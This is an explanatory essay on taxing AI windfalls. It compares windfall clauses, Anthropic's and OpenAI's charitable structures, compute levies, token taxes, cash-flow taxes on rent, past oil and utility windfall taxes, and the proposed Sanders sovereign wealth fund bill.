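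A recent stock sale gives some evidence of how investors react to a large charitable commitment. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholder approval. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's stock the following month at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range at which the company had marketed it. The commitment did not deter them, but 5 percent of the shares is a known cost, and investors might be more wary of giving up a rising share of future profits.

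### Would the chief executive control the money?

Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that a clause could make the AI race more dangerous. Most of a company's profit normally belongs to many investors, including pension funds and people with modest savings. If the clause makes the company give some of that profit away and the chief executive chooses the recipients, it moves power from those investors to one person.

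Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 5 percent of a firm with $2.4 trillion of profit has a $120 billion share of that profit. With a clause, the executive's share falls to about $107 billion, but they also decide where $250.8 billion of donations go, so they control about three times as much money. Rival executives may own some of the winning company through investment funds, so they would receive less than they would without the clause. They might also see the winner spend hundreds of billions of dollars on political causes they oppose.

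In the race model, this would increase e, the hostility between firms. If e rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and the pledge did nothing to offset it, Firm X's safety would fall from 0.40 to 0.25.

O'Keefe and colleagues would give control of the money to the distributor, not the chief executive, but Larks expects management to have most of the influence in practice. Larks also expects company boards to do little to restrain management, since many technology founders hold shares with extra votes or have friendly directors. Larks proposes that all the firms agree on the same beneficiaries in advance. That would largely meet the objection, because a chief executive would have no reason to race for control of money that would go to the same place whoever won.

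Anthropic's new fund is closer to what Larks feared. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which says it chose this form over a charity to keep its options open. Possible uses include large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, the uses that would most alarm its rivals. It has not yet explained in detail how the fund will be governed.

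### What AI companies have promised so far

No AI firm has publicly signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest, with a different kind of promise. It also helped fund the 2020 report on the clause, which lists an OpenAI contact address for O'Keefe.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million stake produced $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap worked much like Bostrom's ceiling, but it applied to each investor's return instead of the firm's annual profit.

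The cap lasted six years. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the cap had made sense when one AI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a field with many strong companies. OpenAI restructured that October, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan. It replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, so the investor in the example would now keep all $3 billion.

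The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received shares in it. In *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, Pritchard (2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025: $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to receive more shares.

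Whether the public gained from this exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The Foundation has a valuable asset now, whereas the cap might never have produced anything. But if OpenAI earns the kind of profit a windfall clause is meant for, the Foundation will receive about a quarter of it instead of nearly everything above the investors' limits. The nonprofit board that stood to collect under the cap also controlled the company, which wanted to remove the cap to raise money more easily. A promise to an independent distributor would have been harder to renegotiate.

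The Foundation has so far spent little of its wealth. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a tax filing that the *New York Times* obtained, adds that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars. The $1 billion is 0.6 percent of what the Foundation held at the end of 2025.

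The largest promise at Anthropic is its seven founders' personal pledge to give away 80 percent of their stakes. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg 2026) reported that each founder holds about 240 million shares. At the price of the public offering, the pledged shares are worth $112 billion. But Canelakes found that Anthropic's securities filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when, and they cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering.

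About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, worth an estimated $23 billion. The company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer employees. These pledges avoid the conscription objection, at least for the employees' own shares, because the employees chose to give them.

The fund is the part of Anthropic's plans that most resembles a windfall clause. It held 846.8 million shares worth about $74 billion on November 23, 2026, and the board may add another 2 percent of the company each time its value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund already holds far more than the illustrative clause would have required, since Anthropic would have owed nothing for 2025. But if annual profit reached $2.4 trillion, a 5 percent stake's share would be $120 billion a year, less than half of what the clause would take. Adding another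 2 percent three times would make up the difference, but the board doesn't have to do so.

Anthropic's legal form doesn't commit it to a particular amount either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if they think the directors haven't struck the required balance, but the people the company is supposed to benefit can't.

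## What would a compute levy tax, and what would it do to AI investment?

A legislature can impose a compute levy on firms that would never sign a windfall clause, so the levy doesn't depend on firms keeping their word. But the legislature has to choose what to measure, and firms can avoid the tax in a different way under each choice. The table includes the token tax for comparison.

| Base | Measure | Who files the return | Main way to avoid it | Behaviour it discourages |
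|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number or price of AI chips bought | Chip seller or importer | Install the chips abroad | Replacing old chips with better ones |
| Data-centre capacity | Maximum power, or cost of buildings and equipment | Data-centre owner | Split one large site into several small ones | Building, including spare capacity |
| Computing time | Hours of chip use, number of calculations, or the price paid for them | Data-centre operator | Own the computers, so that nobody sends a bill | Training and running models |
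| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours | Operator or power company | Move to another country | Using power-hungry chips |
| Tokens sold | Number or price of tokens | AI firm | Run a free model on private machines | Using AI |

### From chips to electricity

A tax on chips would be fairly easy to collect, since few companies sell them. But firms would pay it only once, at purchase, so those that had already filled their data centres would have an advantage over newcomers.

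Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would make data-centre capacity more expensive without creating a new tax. American firms can deduct the full price of servers from taxable profit in the year they buy them, under a rule called bonus depreciation. The bill would end this for AI data centres. Suppose a firm buys $10 billion of servers and pays the 21 percent federal tax on profit. Deducting the full price at once saves it $2.1 billion this year. Deducting a fifth each year saves the same total over five years, but if the firm could earn 8 percent a year on the money, the delay costs it about $290 million. The change would therefore work like a tax of about 3 percent on servers.

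Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would end the deduction too. He would also tax data centres' revenue, which comes close to taxing computing time. In *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), the committee's Democratic staff suggest a low single-digit rate on the receipts of whoever runs the data centre and can sell its services, even if someone else owns the building. The tax would exempt small local operators and ordinary corporate IT departments. For all but the largest companies, it would also fall in proportion to older equipment's share of the total, so a data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would get a 20 percent reduction.

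A tax on receipts misses companies that run AI on their own computers, because they don't bill themselves. For the largest operators and customers, the staff would therefore calculate a minimum from a data centre's costs plus a profit markup, and tax that amount if it exceeded actual receipts. For example, a data centre might bill its parent company $1 billion a year. If the formula counted $2 billion for a year's share of the buildings and equipment and $1 billion for rent, wages and electricity, then added a 20 percent markup, the minimum would be $3.6 billion. At a rate of 2 percent, the operator would owe $72 million instead of $20 million. The staff have not settled the rate, the markup or the share of equipment costs to count, and operators would have good reason to contest all three.

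Electricity is easier to measure because data centres already have meters. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at any data centre above 1 megawatt. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe about $88 million. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That is about 0.25 percent of the roughly $700 billion that Wyden's staff say the largest cloud companies will spend on data centres this year, so the tax would hardly affect decisions to build.

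An electricity tax also applies regardless of what the power is for, so a bank running payment servers and a video-streaming service would pay the same rate as an AI company. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants her energy tax to charge larger data centres more, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*.

### How a token tax would work

Only AI firms above some level of revenue would have to add the surcharge that Irwin and colleagues propose. They would have a reason to under-report the tokens they sell, and outsiders could not easily catch them. The same text can divide into different numbers of tokens, a model may produce hidden reasoning that no auditor sees, and a firm may secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one it advertises. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose checks in three steps:

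1. The company that owns the computers compares the firm's reported token count with its own usage records.
2. If that fails, the government charges the firm for the average number of tokens that its type of model uses, with separate averages for different languages.
3. If the average doesn't work either, the firm has to show outside auditors how its model generates text.

By their own account, only the third step would work today, because researchers have not solved the technical problems in the other two. It is also the step firms would resist most, because it exposes trade secrets.

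Counting tokens matters less when the tax is on revenue. If a customer pays $1 million, a 10 percent tax is $100,000 whether the firm supplied one billion tokens or ten billion. The count mainly helps reveal unreported sales. Representative Greg Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), has a simpler safeguard. A firm owes the larger of the token charge and the revenue charge, so it gains little by changing what it calls a token.

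Companies that run AI for themselves are harder to tax. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it without buying tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, along with devices that report how owners use the chips. That would require much of the same infrastructure as a compute levy. Casar would instead tax companies that use open-weight models to reduce workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Tax officials would then have to establish why a company employed fewer people, which is much harder than reading usage from a meter.

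*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes less detailed proposals from two other politicians. Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed a token tax of "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data. Senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies contribute to a fund for workers. Kelly said the contribution might be a tax but did not commit to one.

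| Sponsor | Charge | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Warren | Tax on the energy that data centres use | Opinion article |
| Wyden | Low single-digit tax on data-centre receipts | White paper in August 2026, which promised draft legislation in the autumn |
| Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Bill introduced in August 2026 |
| Warner | End of bonus depreciation for AI data centres | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
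| Casar | 2 percent of token value or 3 percent of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Bill introduced on August 6, 2026 and sent to two House committees |
| Kelly | Contributions to an "AI Horizon Fund" | Outline without an amount, as of May 2026 |
| Steyer | Fraction of a cent per unit of data | Campaign proposal without an exact rate, as of May 2026 |

The three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

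### Why economists object to taxing inputs

Most computing is an input that businesses buy to make something else. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government that can freely tax finished goods should generally not tax such inputs, a result known as production efficiency.

Suppose an accountant can prepare a tax return using either $40 of computing or $45 of clerical work, and competition keeps her price equal to her costs. A 20 percent levy raises the cost of computing to $48, so she hires a clerk and charges $45. The government collects nothing, and the job uses $45 of resources instead of $40. If the government instead put a $5 tax on the finished return, the accountant would keep using computing. Her customer would still pay $45, and the government would collect $5.

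This example assumes that prices reflect real costs. If $6 of the clerk's $45 is payroll tax, her work may use only $39 of resources. The accountant would then choose computing because of the tax, even though the clerk is cheaper for the economy as a whole. A 15 percent levy would raise the cost of computing to $46, and the accountant would choose the clerk instead.

Economists disagree about whether the American tax system favours machines in this way. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate is around 25 percent on labour and about 5 percent on equipment and software. Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, rejects that comparison in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, arguing that firms can deduct wages as fully as equipment and that workers bear payroll taxes through lower pay. If so, the clerk would cost $45 even without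 the payroll tax, and there would be no tax advantage for the levy to correct.

Even if Michel is wrong, a government could fix the problem by cutting payroll taxes. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, recommends removing any bias against labour before introducing a tax on machines. That would target the bias more precisely than a levy, but it would reduce government revenue instead of raising it.

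### A different tax for each stage of automation

A compute levy taxes capital (things people build in order to produce more later), while a token tax on final users taxes consumption. Korinek and Lockwood use production efficiency to decide when each tax makes sense, and the answer depends on how far automation has gone.

In what they call stage 1, AI does most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. Taxes on work can no longer pay for much. In their model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of the economy, is:

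Maximum revenue = L ÷ (1 + εL)

Here L is labour's share of income and ε measures how much people cut their work when the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46 percent of the economy to less than 10 percent as labour's share falls from 60 percent to 10 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood would replace much of that revenue with taxes on consumption, which do not discourage saving. Suppose a woman can spend $100 now or invest it and spend $200 in ten years. A permanent tax that takes a fifth of all spending leaves her with $80 now or $160 later, so waiting still doubles her money. A tax that takes half of her investment return leaves her with $100 now or $150 later, so she has less reason to invest. A compute levy also reduces the incentive to invest. They would use it in stage 1 only if evasion or other practical problems limited how much a consumption tax could raise.

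A token tax passes this test only if it exempts businesses. Steyer's campaign said his would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers, which is the reverse of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend. But exempting businesses can greatly reduce revenue. If companies bought three quarters of what Firm X sells, a 10 percent token tax would raise $10 billion instead of $40 billion. The government would have to collect the other $30 billion by taxing the goods and services those companies sell.

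### The harvesting problem

In stage 2, AI systems produce most of the output and use it for their own purposes, such as building more AI. A consumption tax then misses most of the economy, because people no longer do most of the consuming. Korinek and Lockwood see a role at this stage for taxing computing equipment directly. They compare choosing the rate to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow.

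Their model has a single AI entity that owns all the capital. Each year it spends part of its resources on its own goals, which the government cannot tax. The government takes a fraction τ of what is left, and people live entirely on that. The remainder becomes the next year's capital. People value each doubling of their consumption equally, and they count a benefit next year as worth β times the same benefit today. Adding up all future years gives:

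Total benefit = ln τ ÷ (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − β)² + a part that τ does not affect

The first term rises with the tax rate because people receive more of the existing capital. The second falls because less capital is left to grow. Their sum is highest when τ = 1 − β. Economists commonly put β at about 0.96, which gives a tax rate of about 4 percent.

This is 4 percent of the capital plus its return, not 4 percent of profit. If the entity starts with 100 units and has 120 after a year, people receive 4.8 units, almost a quarter of the growth. The other 115.2 units keep growing.

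The figure depends on how people value extra consumption. If they cared more about steady consumption over time, they would want to take more now from a fast-growing economy. Korinek and Lockwood calculate a best rate of about 11 percent with one standard set of values and the same 20 percent return.

The calculation is of little use for deciding how heavily to tax data centres today, because people still own them and spend much of what they earn. It also assumes that an AI entity owning all the world's capital would pay the tax. A government would need to keep a great deal of power over such an entity to collect anything, and the model includes no account of how it could keep that power.

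### When software becomes cheap and hardware stays scarce

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar order of taxes through a different argument. Production in their model needs both physical capital, such as robots and computers, and instructions, which come from either people or AI software. Adding more of one is not much use without more of the other.

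In a factory where every robot needs one copy of a program, another copy costs almost nothing to make, while another robot takes metal, energy and time. Once there are more copies than robots, an extra copy adds nothing to output, so its price falls and the robots' owners receive most of the income. In the model, if AI can do every essential task, physical capital's share of all income approaches 100 percent and AI software's share approaches zero. If some essential tasks still need people, software's share also shrinks towards zero, but workers and the owners of physical capital divide the rest.

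A token tax could reduce inequality at first, perhaps more than a tax on capital, because very few people own AI companies. In the long run, it is the least effective of the policies that Growiec and colleagues compare. A tax on computers and robots keeps reducing inequality, as long as the government distributes the money widely.

Growiec and colleagues differ from Korinek and Lockwood partly because their purpose is to measure inequality. They mostly leave out how taxes affect investment, and that effect is the main reason Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid a compute levy in stage 1. A government could accept both analyses and still have to decide how much growth to give up for a more equal distribution.

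The prediction about software may also apply less to actual token taxes than to the one in the model. Of the $400 billion that customers pay Firm X for tokens, $180 billion goes to the owners of computers. A percentage tax on token sales would therefore apply to the cost of hardware as well as the income from software. The tax would fail if the owners of computers used AI themselves and stopped selling tokens. Software's share might also stay high if one company owned a program that nobody else could match, because it could keep charging for copies that cost it nothing.

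### When profits or prices fall

A firm owes a compute levy whether or not it makes a profit. A 10 percent levy on Firm X's $180 billion of computing raises $18 billion, which is 12 percent of its profit in a good year. If its revenue falls from $400 billion to $250 billion while its costs stay the same, its profit before the levy is zero, but it still owes $18 billion and so loses that amount. In the same year, Casar's 3 percent tax on AI revenue would take $7.5 billion, and a windfall clause would take nothing.

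This makes revenue from a levy steadier than revenue from a profit tax, which helps a government meet its regular expenses. But the burden falls hardest on firms that are still investing ahead of their sales, and firms with large reserves can survive it more easily than start-ups can.

A fixed fee creates a different problem, because it becomes a larger share of the price as the price falls. Suppose the government charges 10 cents on a quantity of tokens that sells for $1. If the price falls 13-fold, to about 7.7 cents, the fee rises from 10 percent of the price to 130 percent.

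That figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test of AI ability, has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of a level of performance, not the price of a token, a chip or an hour of computing. Performance can become cheaper because tokens cost less or because better models need fewer of them. If a model needed a thirteenth as many tokens for the same job, the fee for that job would fall 13-fold too. A fee per token would therefore reach 130 percent within a year only if the whole improvement came from cheaper tokens.

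Irwin and colleagues see a steady charge per token as an advantage. In their example, a firm learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half as many calculations. A fee on calculations would fall by half, even though the AI replaces as much human work as before. They expect the token tax to stay the same. That would be true of a fixed fee per token, but they propose taxing a percentage of the bill, and that tax would fall if the firm passed its savings on to customers.

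### Would a levy raise enough money?

Supporters of AI taxes often want both to slow automation and to pay for its effects, but these aims conflict. Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks what the government can tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. They add that a tax on the computing used in training would raise less money as training became more efficient. They would rather tax capital income more heavily in general.

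Michel notes that even a 100 percent tax on all AI spending, which one optimistic forecast puts at $1.4 trillion next year, would not cover the federal deficit. But the deficit is a very demanding comparison. A 10 percent tax would raise $140 billion if that spending did not shrink or move elsewhere. That is about a third of the $404 billion that the Congressional Budget Office expects from corporate taxes in 2026, but only 8 percent of the $1.8 trillion it expects from payroll taxes, so a levy could pay for a large jobs programme but could not replace taxes on work.

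Casar answers that the revenue would arrive when the country needed it. In a New York Times interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, he said that AI use would grow as unemployment grew, whereas corporate profits might have little to do with AI. Together with the rising rate, this makes the tax a kind of insurance, though firms would pay the starting rate even if unemployment never rose.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, questions whether the country needs the insurance. ITIF calculates that labour's share of American income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in one year before total tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years, that share has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary automation will reduce total tax revenue, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly every job, since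 no earlier machine could.

### Would it slow growth or steer it?

A levy raises costs for every business that uses AI, and ITIF expects small firms to be the most likely to give up on AI. Albrecht adds that the cost builds up as one business sells to another, and compares it to a 10 percent tariff on car parts that becomes a 30 percent tax on the finished car. A compute levy would usually add much less. If computing makes up 20 percent of a product's production cost, a 10 percent levy raises that cost by 2 percent. The increase could be larger if each business in the chain added a percentage markup, but it would still depend on how much computing went into the product.

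A compute levy's larger cost may be the investment it discourages. Albrecht suggests that computing might even deserve a subsidy, because companies learn from each other's work and cheaper chips help industries the chipmaker never thought of. He is cautious about this argument, since almost any industry can claim such benefits and people worried about AI can point to harms in the same way.

The best reply is that slowing some kinds of AI could be a benefit. Korinek and Lockwood describe Korinek's work with Joseph Stiglitz on steering technology towards helping workers. Suppose a hospital can buy a system that replaces its radiologists or one that helps them read more scans. The first may be slightly more profitable but push down radiologists' wages across the country. If the government could compensate radiologists cheaply, it should allow the first system and share the gains. If compensation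 is expensive or politically impossible, discouraging that system can leave people better off overall, even though it breaks the rule against taxing inputs.

Korinek and Lockwood say that similar reasoning applies to compute and token taxes. But a compute levy is a clumsy way to steer, because both of the hospital's systems run on the same chips. If the one that helps radiologists needs more computing, the levy pushes the hospital towards the one that replaces them. Casar's rule for open-weight models is better targeted because it depends on whether the company is cutting workforce costs, but that also makes it harder to enforce. Steering can also achieve little once AI can do almost everything more cheaply than people can, because there is little left for technology to help workers do.

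### Would computing move abroad?

Firm X would owe the $18 billion levy only if it kept its computing in the country. Suppose it could rent the same computing abroad for 6 percent more. It would stay and pay $9 billion under a 5 percent levy, but a 10 percent levy would raise nothing because moving all its computing abroad would be cheaper.

Nobody knows how high a levy would have to be to drive AI investment abroad. ITIF says that AI firms facing opposition to data centres in the United States have already begun looking at Brazil and Mexico, and Albrecht expects a levy to push training towards Canada or the Gulf states. The Tax Foundation warns that even ending bonus depreciation for data centres could send investment overseas. These concerns are reasonable for a high levy imposed by one country, but less persuasive for Salinas's levy of one cent per kilowatt-hour, which would be a tiny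 part of the cost of an AI data centre.

Wyden's staff reply that the United States leads in advanced data centres and that obstacles other than tax may keep firms from leaving. They have not decided how to treat the most important case, foreign data centres that serve American customers. For data centres in space, they propose requiring American customers to withhold tax from their payments. A similar rule might work for data centres in Canada, but it would cover only payments to outside suppliers, not a company's use of its own computers there.

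A token tax avoids much of this problem because it is charged where the customer is. If a household in Greece pays for an AI service, Greece can tax the sale whether the computers are in Athens or Texas. This also gives countries without AI companies a share of the revenue, which a levy on data centres would not.

Countries that adopt a compute levy might not be able to keep it. When European countries taxed the sales of digital companies, most of them American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy and AI laws, because a large market is harder to threaten than a small one.

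An agreement between the countries that host the computers would go further. In one plan that Growiec and colleagues discuss, governments would cap the total number of AI chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would have to buy permits before building, so they would have fewer chances to hide income afterwards. But companies would be tempted to build in any country that stayed outside the agreement.

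## Can a levy take only the windfall, through profits or shares?

A 10 percent levy on Firm X's $180 billion of computing would raise $18 billion. A 20 percent tax on rent would raise the same amount, because it would exempt the $60 billion of profit that the firm's investors needed and apply only to the other $90 billion. If profit fell while computing costs stayed the same, the levy would still take $18 billion, but the tax on rent would take less.

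| Profit before either tax | Profit above the normal return | 10% compute levy | 20% tax on rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 8 |
| 60 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 0 | None | 18 | 0 |

A tax on rent also leaves investment decisions unchanged. Suppose Firm X can build a data centre at one of two sites, which would earn $5 billion and $3 billion more than its investors need. A 20 percent tax on rent would reduce these surpluses to $4 billion and $2.4 billion. The firm would still build at the first site, and would do the same if the rate were 80 percent.

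This argument assumes that the firm can't earn the same rent elsewhere. An oil company can't move an oil field, but an AI firm might be able to move its models and staff to Canada, and a high tax on rent would give it a reason to.

### How a cash-flow tax finds the rent

To tax rent directly, officials have to decide how much profit investors needed. If Firm X has $600 billion of capital and the normal return is 10 percent, the first $60 billion of profit is exempt. If officials allow only 8 percent, they exempt $48 billion and tax $12 billion that isn't rent.

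A cash-flow tax avoids that decision. The firm deducts the whole cost of an investment in the year it pays for it (full expensing), but it cannot deduct interest. If its deductions exceed its income, the government pays it a refund on the excess at the tax rate.

Suppose a firm spends $100 on a project that returns $110 a year later, and its investors need a 10 percent return. Under a 20 percent cash-flow tax, the firm gets $20 back at once, so its investors put in only $80. A year later the government takes $22 and the investors keep $88, which is still a 10 percent return. The government has in effect bought a fifth of the project and earned the same return as the investors. If the project returns $130 instead, the government receives $26, and the extra $4 is a fifth of the $20 in rent.

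The ban on deducting interest prevents a subsidy. Suppose the firm borrows the $80 at 10 percent and has to repay $88. If it could also deduct the $8 of interest, a project returning only $108 would break even, because the firm would pay 20 percent tax on $100 and have $88 left for the lender. Without the tax break, the project wouldn't be worth doing. American law already permits something like this. Korinek and Lockwood note that when firms can deduct interest and also write off equipment faster than it wears out, the effective tax on a debt-funded investment can be negative.

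Refunds are the hardest part politically. Anthropic lost almost $42 billion in 2025. If all of that counted as negative cash flow, a 20 percent cash-flow tax would have required the government to send the company about $8.4 billion. Some of it probably wouldn't count, because accounting losses include changes in value on paper. American companies normally have to carry a loss forward and deduct it from later profits, which doesn't help a firm that closes.

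Norway shows that refunds can work. Since 2022 it has run its special tax on oil companies as a cash-flow tax and paid out the tax value of their losses. This tax and the ordinary corporate tax bring the combined rate on oil profits to 78 percent. But Norway's government can be fairly sure that the oil will stay in Norway.

### When only one firm in ten succeeds

Refunds matter most when nearly all firms fail. Suppose ten AI firms each invest $10 billion, and a year later one of them earns $110 billion while the others earn nothing. Each firm has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so its expected payoff is $11 billion. That is the 10 percent return investors need, with no rent on top.

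Now suppose the government sees the winner's profit and then takes 20 percent of everything above $11 billion, which is the winner's own stake plus a 10 percent return. It collects $19.8 billion. The table compares this with a cash-flow tax at the same rate.

| | No tax | 20% tax on the winner alone | 20% cash-flow tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own outlay | $10 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
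| What the winner keeps | $110 billion | $90.2 billion | $88 billion |
| Average payoff per firm | $11 billion | $9.02 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Average return | 10% | −9.8% | 10% |

The tax on the winner turns a reasonable bet into a losing one, so investors who expected it would stay out. The winner's apparent rent was quasi-rent. The cash-flow tax leaves the bet as good as before because the government shares in all ten stakes. It pays out $20 billion and gets back $22 billion, earning only the 10 percent return on its money. This is the correct result because there was no rent to tax.

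A tax without refunds also favours large companies. If one company had made all ten bets, it could have set the nine losses against the one gain and owed nothing. Alphabet can deduct the loss on a failed AI project from its advertising profits, but a specialist start-up has no other profits to deduct it from.

The problem is smaller when the prize is larger. If the winner earned $150 billion, a tax on the winner alone could reach about 29 percent before the bet stopped being worthwhile. A modest tax on successful AI firms may therefore do little harm even if badly designed, while a very high one could stop investment altogether. Nobody knows what tax rate would do that, because it depends on odds that investors can only guess.

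### Why a surprise only works once

A government might try to avoid discouraging investment by taxing investments that firms have already made. A completely unexpected tax on existing capital, such as data centres, raises money without discouraging investment because the capital is already in place. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, this is better than a continuing tax on the normal return, but they reject it as a practical policy because it amounts to expropriation and governments cannot credibly promise never to do it again.

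Suppose investors come to believe there is a one-in-ten chance that the government will take half of any successful AI company. They would then expect to lose, on average, 5 percent of a successful company's value. An investment that once had to return $110 would now have to return about $116, and some projects would no longer go ahead, even if the government never took anything again.

The problem is particularly serious for AI because firms keep needing new investment. Oil companies can earn money for decades from a field they have already developed, but AI chips become outdated within a few years and each new model costs more to train. Most of the capital that would produce a future windfall doesn't exist yet.

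### What past windfall taxes did

The American crude oil windfall profit tax of 1980 taxed each barrel of oil rather than a producer's overall profit. Congress passed it in response to the end of price controls, which let American producers charge the much higher world price. The tax was up to 70 percent of the difference between the selling price and a base price set by law. On a barrel with a base price of $13 that sold for $33, a producer could owe $14. The tax discouraged production because producers owed more for each additional barrel they pumped.

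Salvatore Lazzari of the Congressional Research Service estimated in 2006 that the US windfall profit tax on crude oil had reduced domestic oil production by between 1.2 and 8 percent. The tax raised about $80 billion instead of the forecast $393 billion, mainly because oil prices fell. Producers could deduct it from their taxable income, so the government's net gain was only about $38 billion. By 1987 the tax was raising almost nothing, and Congress repealed it the next year.

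In 1997, Britain's new Labour government imposed a windfall tax on water, electricity and other utilities that earlier governments had sold to private investors for less than they turned out to be worth. It estimated what each company had been worth by multiplying its average annual profit over its first four years in private hands by nine, then charged 23 percent of the amount by which that estimate exceeded the sale price. A company sold for £1 billion that then made £200 million a year would have been valued at £1.8 billion, so it would have owed £184 million.

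The tax raised the £5.2 billion the government wanted, and most of it went to a programme to help unemployed people into work. The companies could do nothing to reduce it, because it depended on profits they had already made. It was described as a one-off and was not repeated. But many of the investors who had bought the shares cheaply had since sold them at a profit, so the tax fell on whoever owned the shares in 1997, including some people who had never had a windfall. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 in November 2026 could be in the same position, since that price already reflects hopes of extraordinary profits.

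European governments had less time to plan in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. The European Union required its members to take at least 33 percent of fossil fuel companies' profits above 120 percent of their average for 2018 to 2021. A company that had averaged €10 billion and then made €20 billion would have owed at least €2.64 billion. The European Commission expected this to raise about €25 billion. It expected another €117 billion from a cap on what low-cost electricity producers could earn, but wholesale prices fell and the EU let the cap expire in June 2023. ExxonMobil sued over the levy on profits, arguing that it would discourage investment.

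Britain's levy on oil and gas profits, also from 2022, shows what can go wrong with deductions. It raised the total tax rate on these profits to 65 percent but allowed such large deductions that, by the Treasury's figures, a company saved 91p in tax for every £1 it invested. Since the company spent only 9p of its own money and kept 35p of each £1 the investment earned, it could break even on a project that returned only about 26p before tax for every £1 spent. The levy was supposed to end in 2025, but later governments raised the rate and extended it to 2030, which gave investors good reason to doubt that a windfall tax would be temporary.

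Britain's 1997 windfall tax has the best record of these taxes, but it would be hard to copy for AI. The government could measure the windfall against the prices at which it had sold the utilities, and the utilities had little choice but to keep investing in Britain. An AI windfall has no such baseline, and a tax on past profits would raise very little because AI companies have mostly made losses so far.

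### What the Sanders bill would do

A levy taken in shares doesn't require measuring profit. Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each company it covers to issue new shares to the US Treasury, in the same classes as its existing ones, until the Treasury held 50 percent of the company. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

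Sanders describes his targets as the largest AI companies, but the bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. Nvidia takes in that much in under five hours. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* (2026) warned that the tax would probably reach well beyond the industry's leaders. It would apply to:

- AI data centres
- chips, computers and networking equipment for those data centres
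- companies that develop or sell models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year
- advanced robotics, including research

The threshold creates a cliff. A robotics company worth $4 billion would owe nothing on AI revenue of $199 million. With $2 million more, it would owe shares worth about $2 billion. Companies near the threshold would have a strong reason to turn customers away or sell part of the business. A windfall function with rising brackets avoids this problem.

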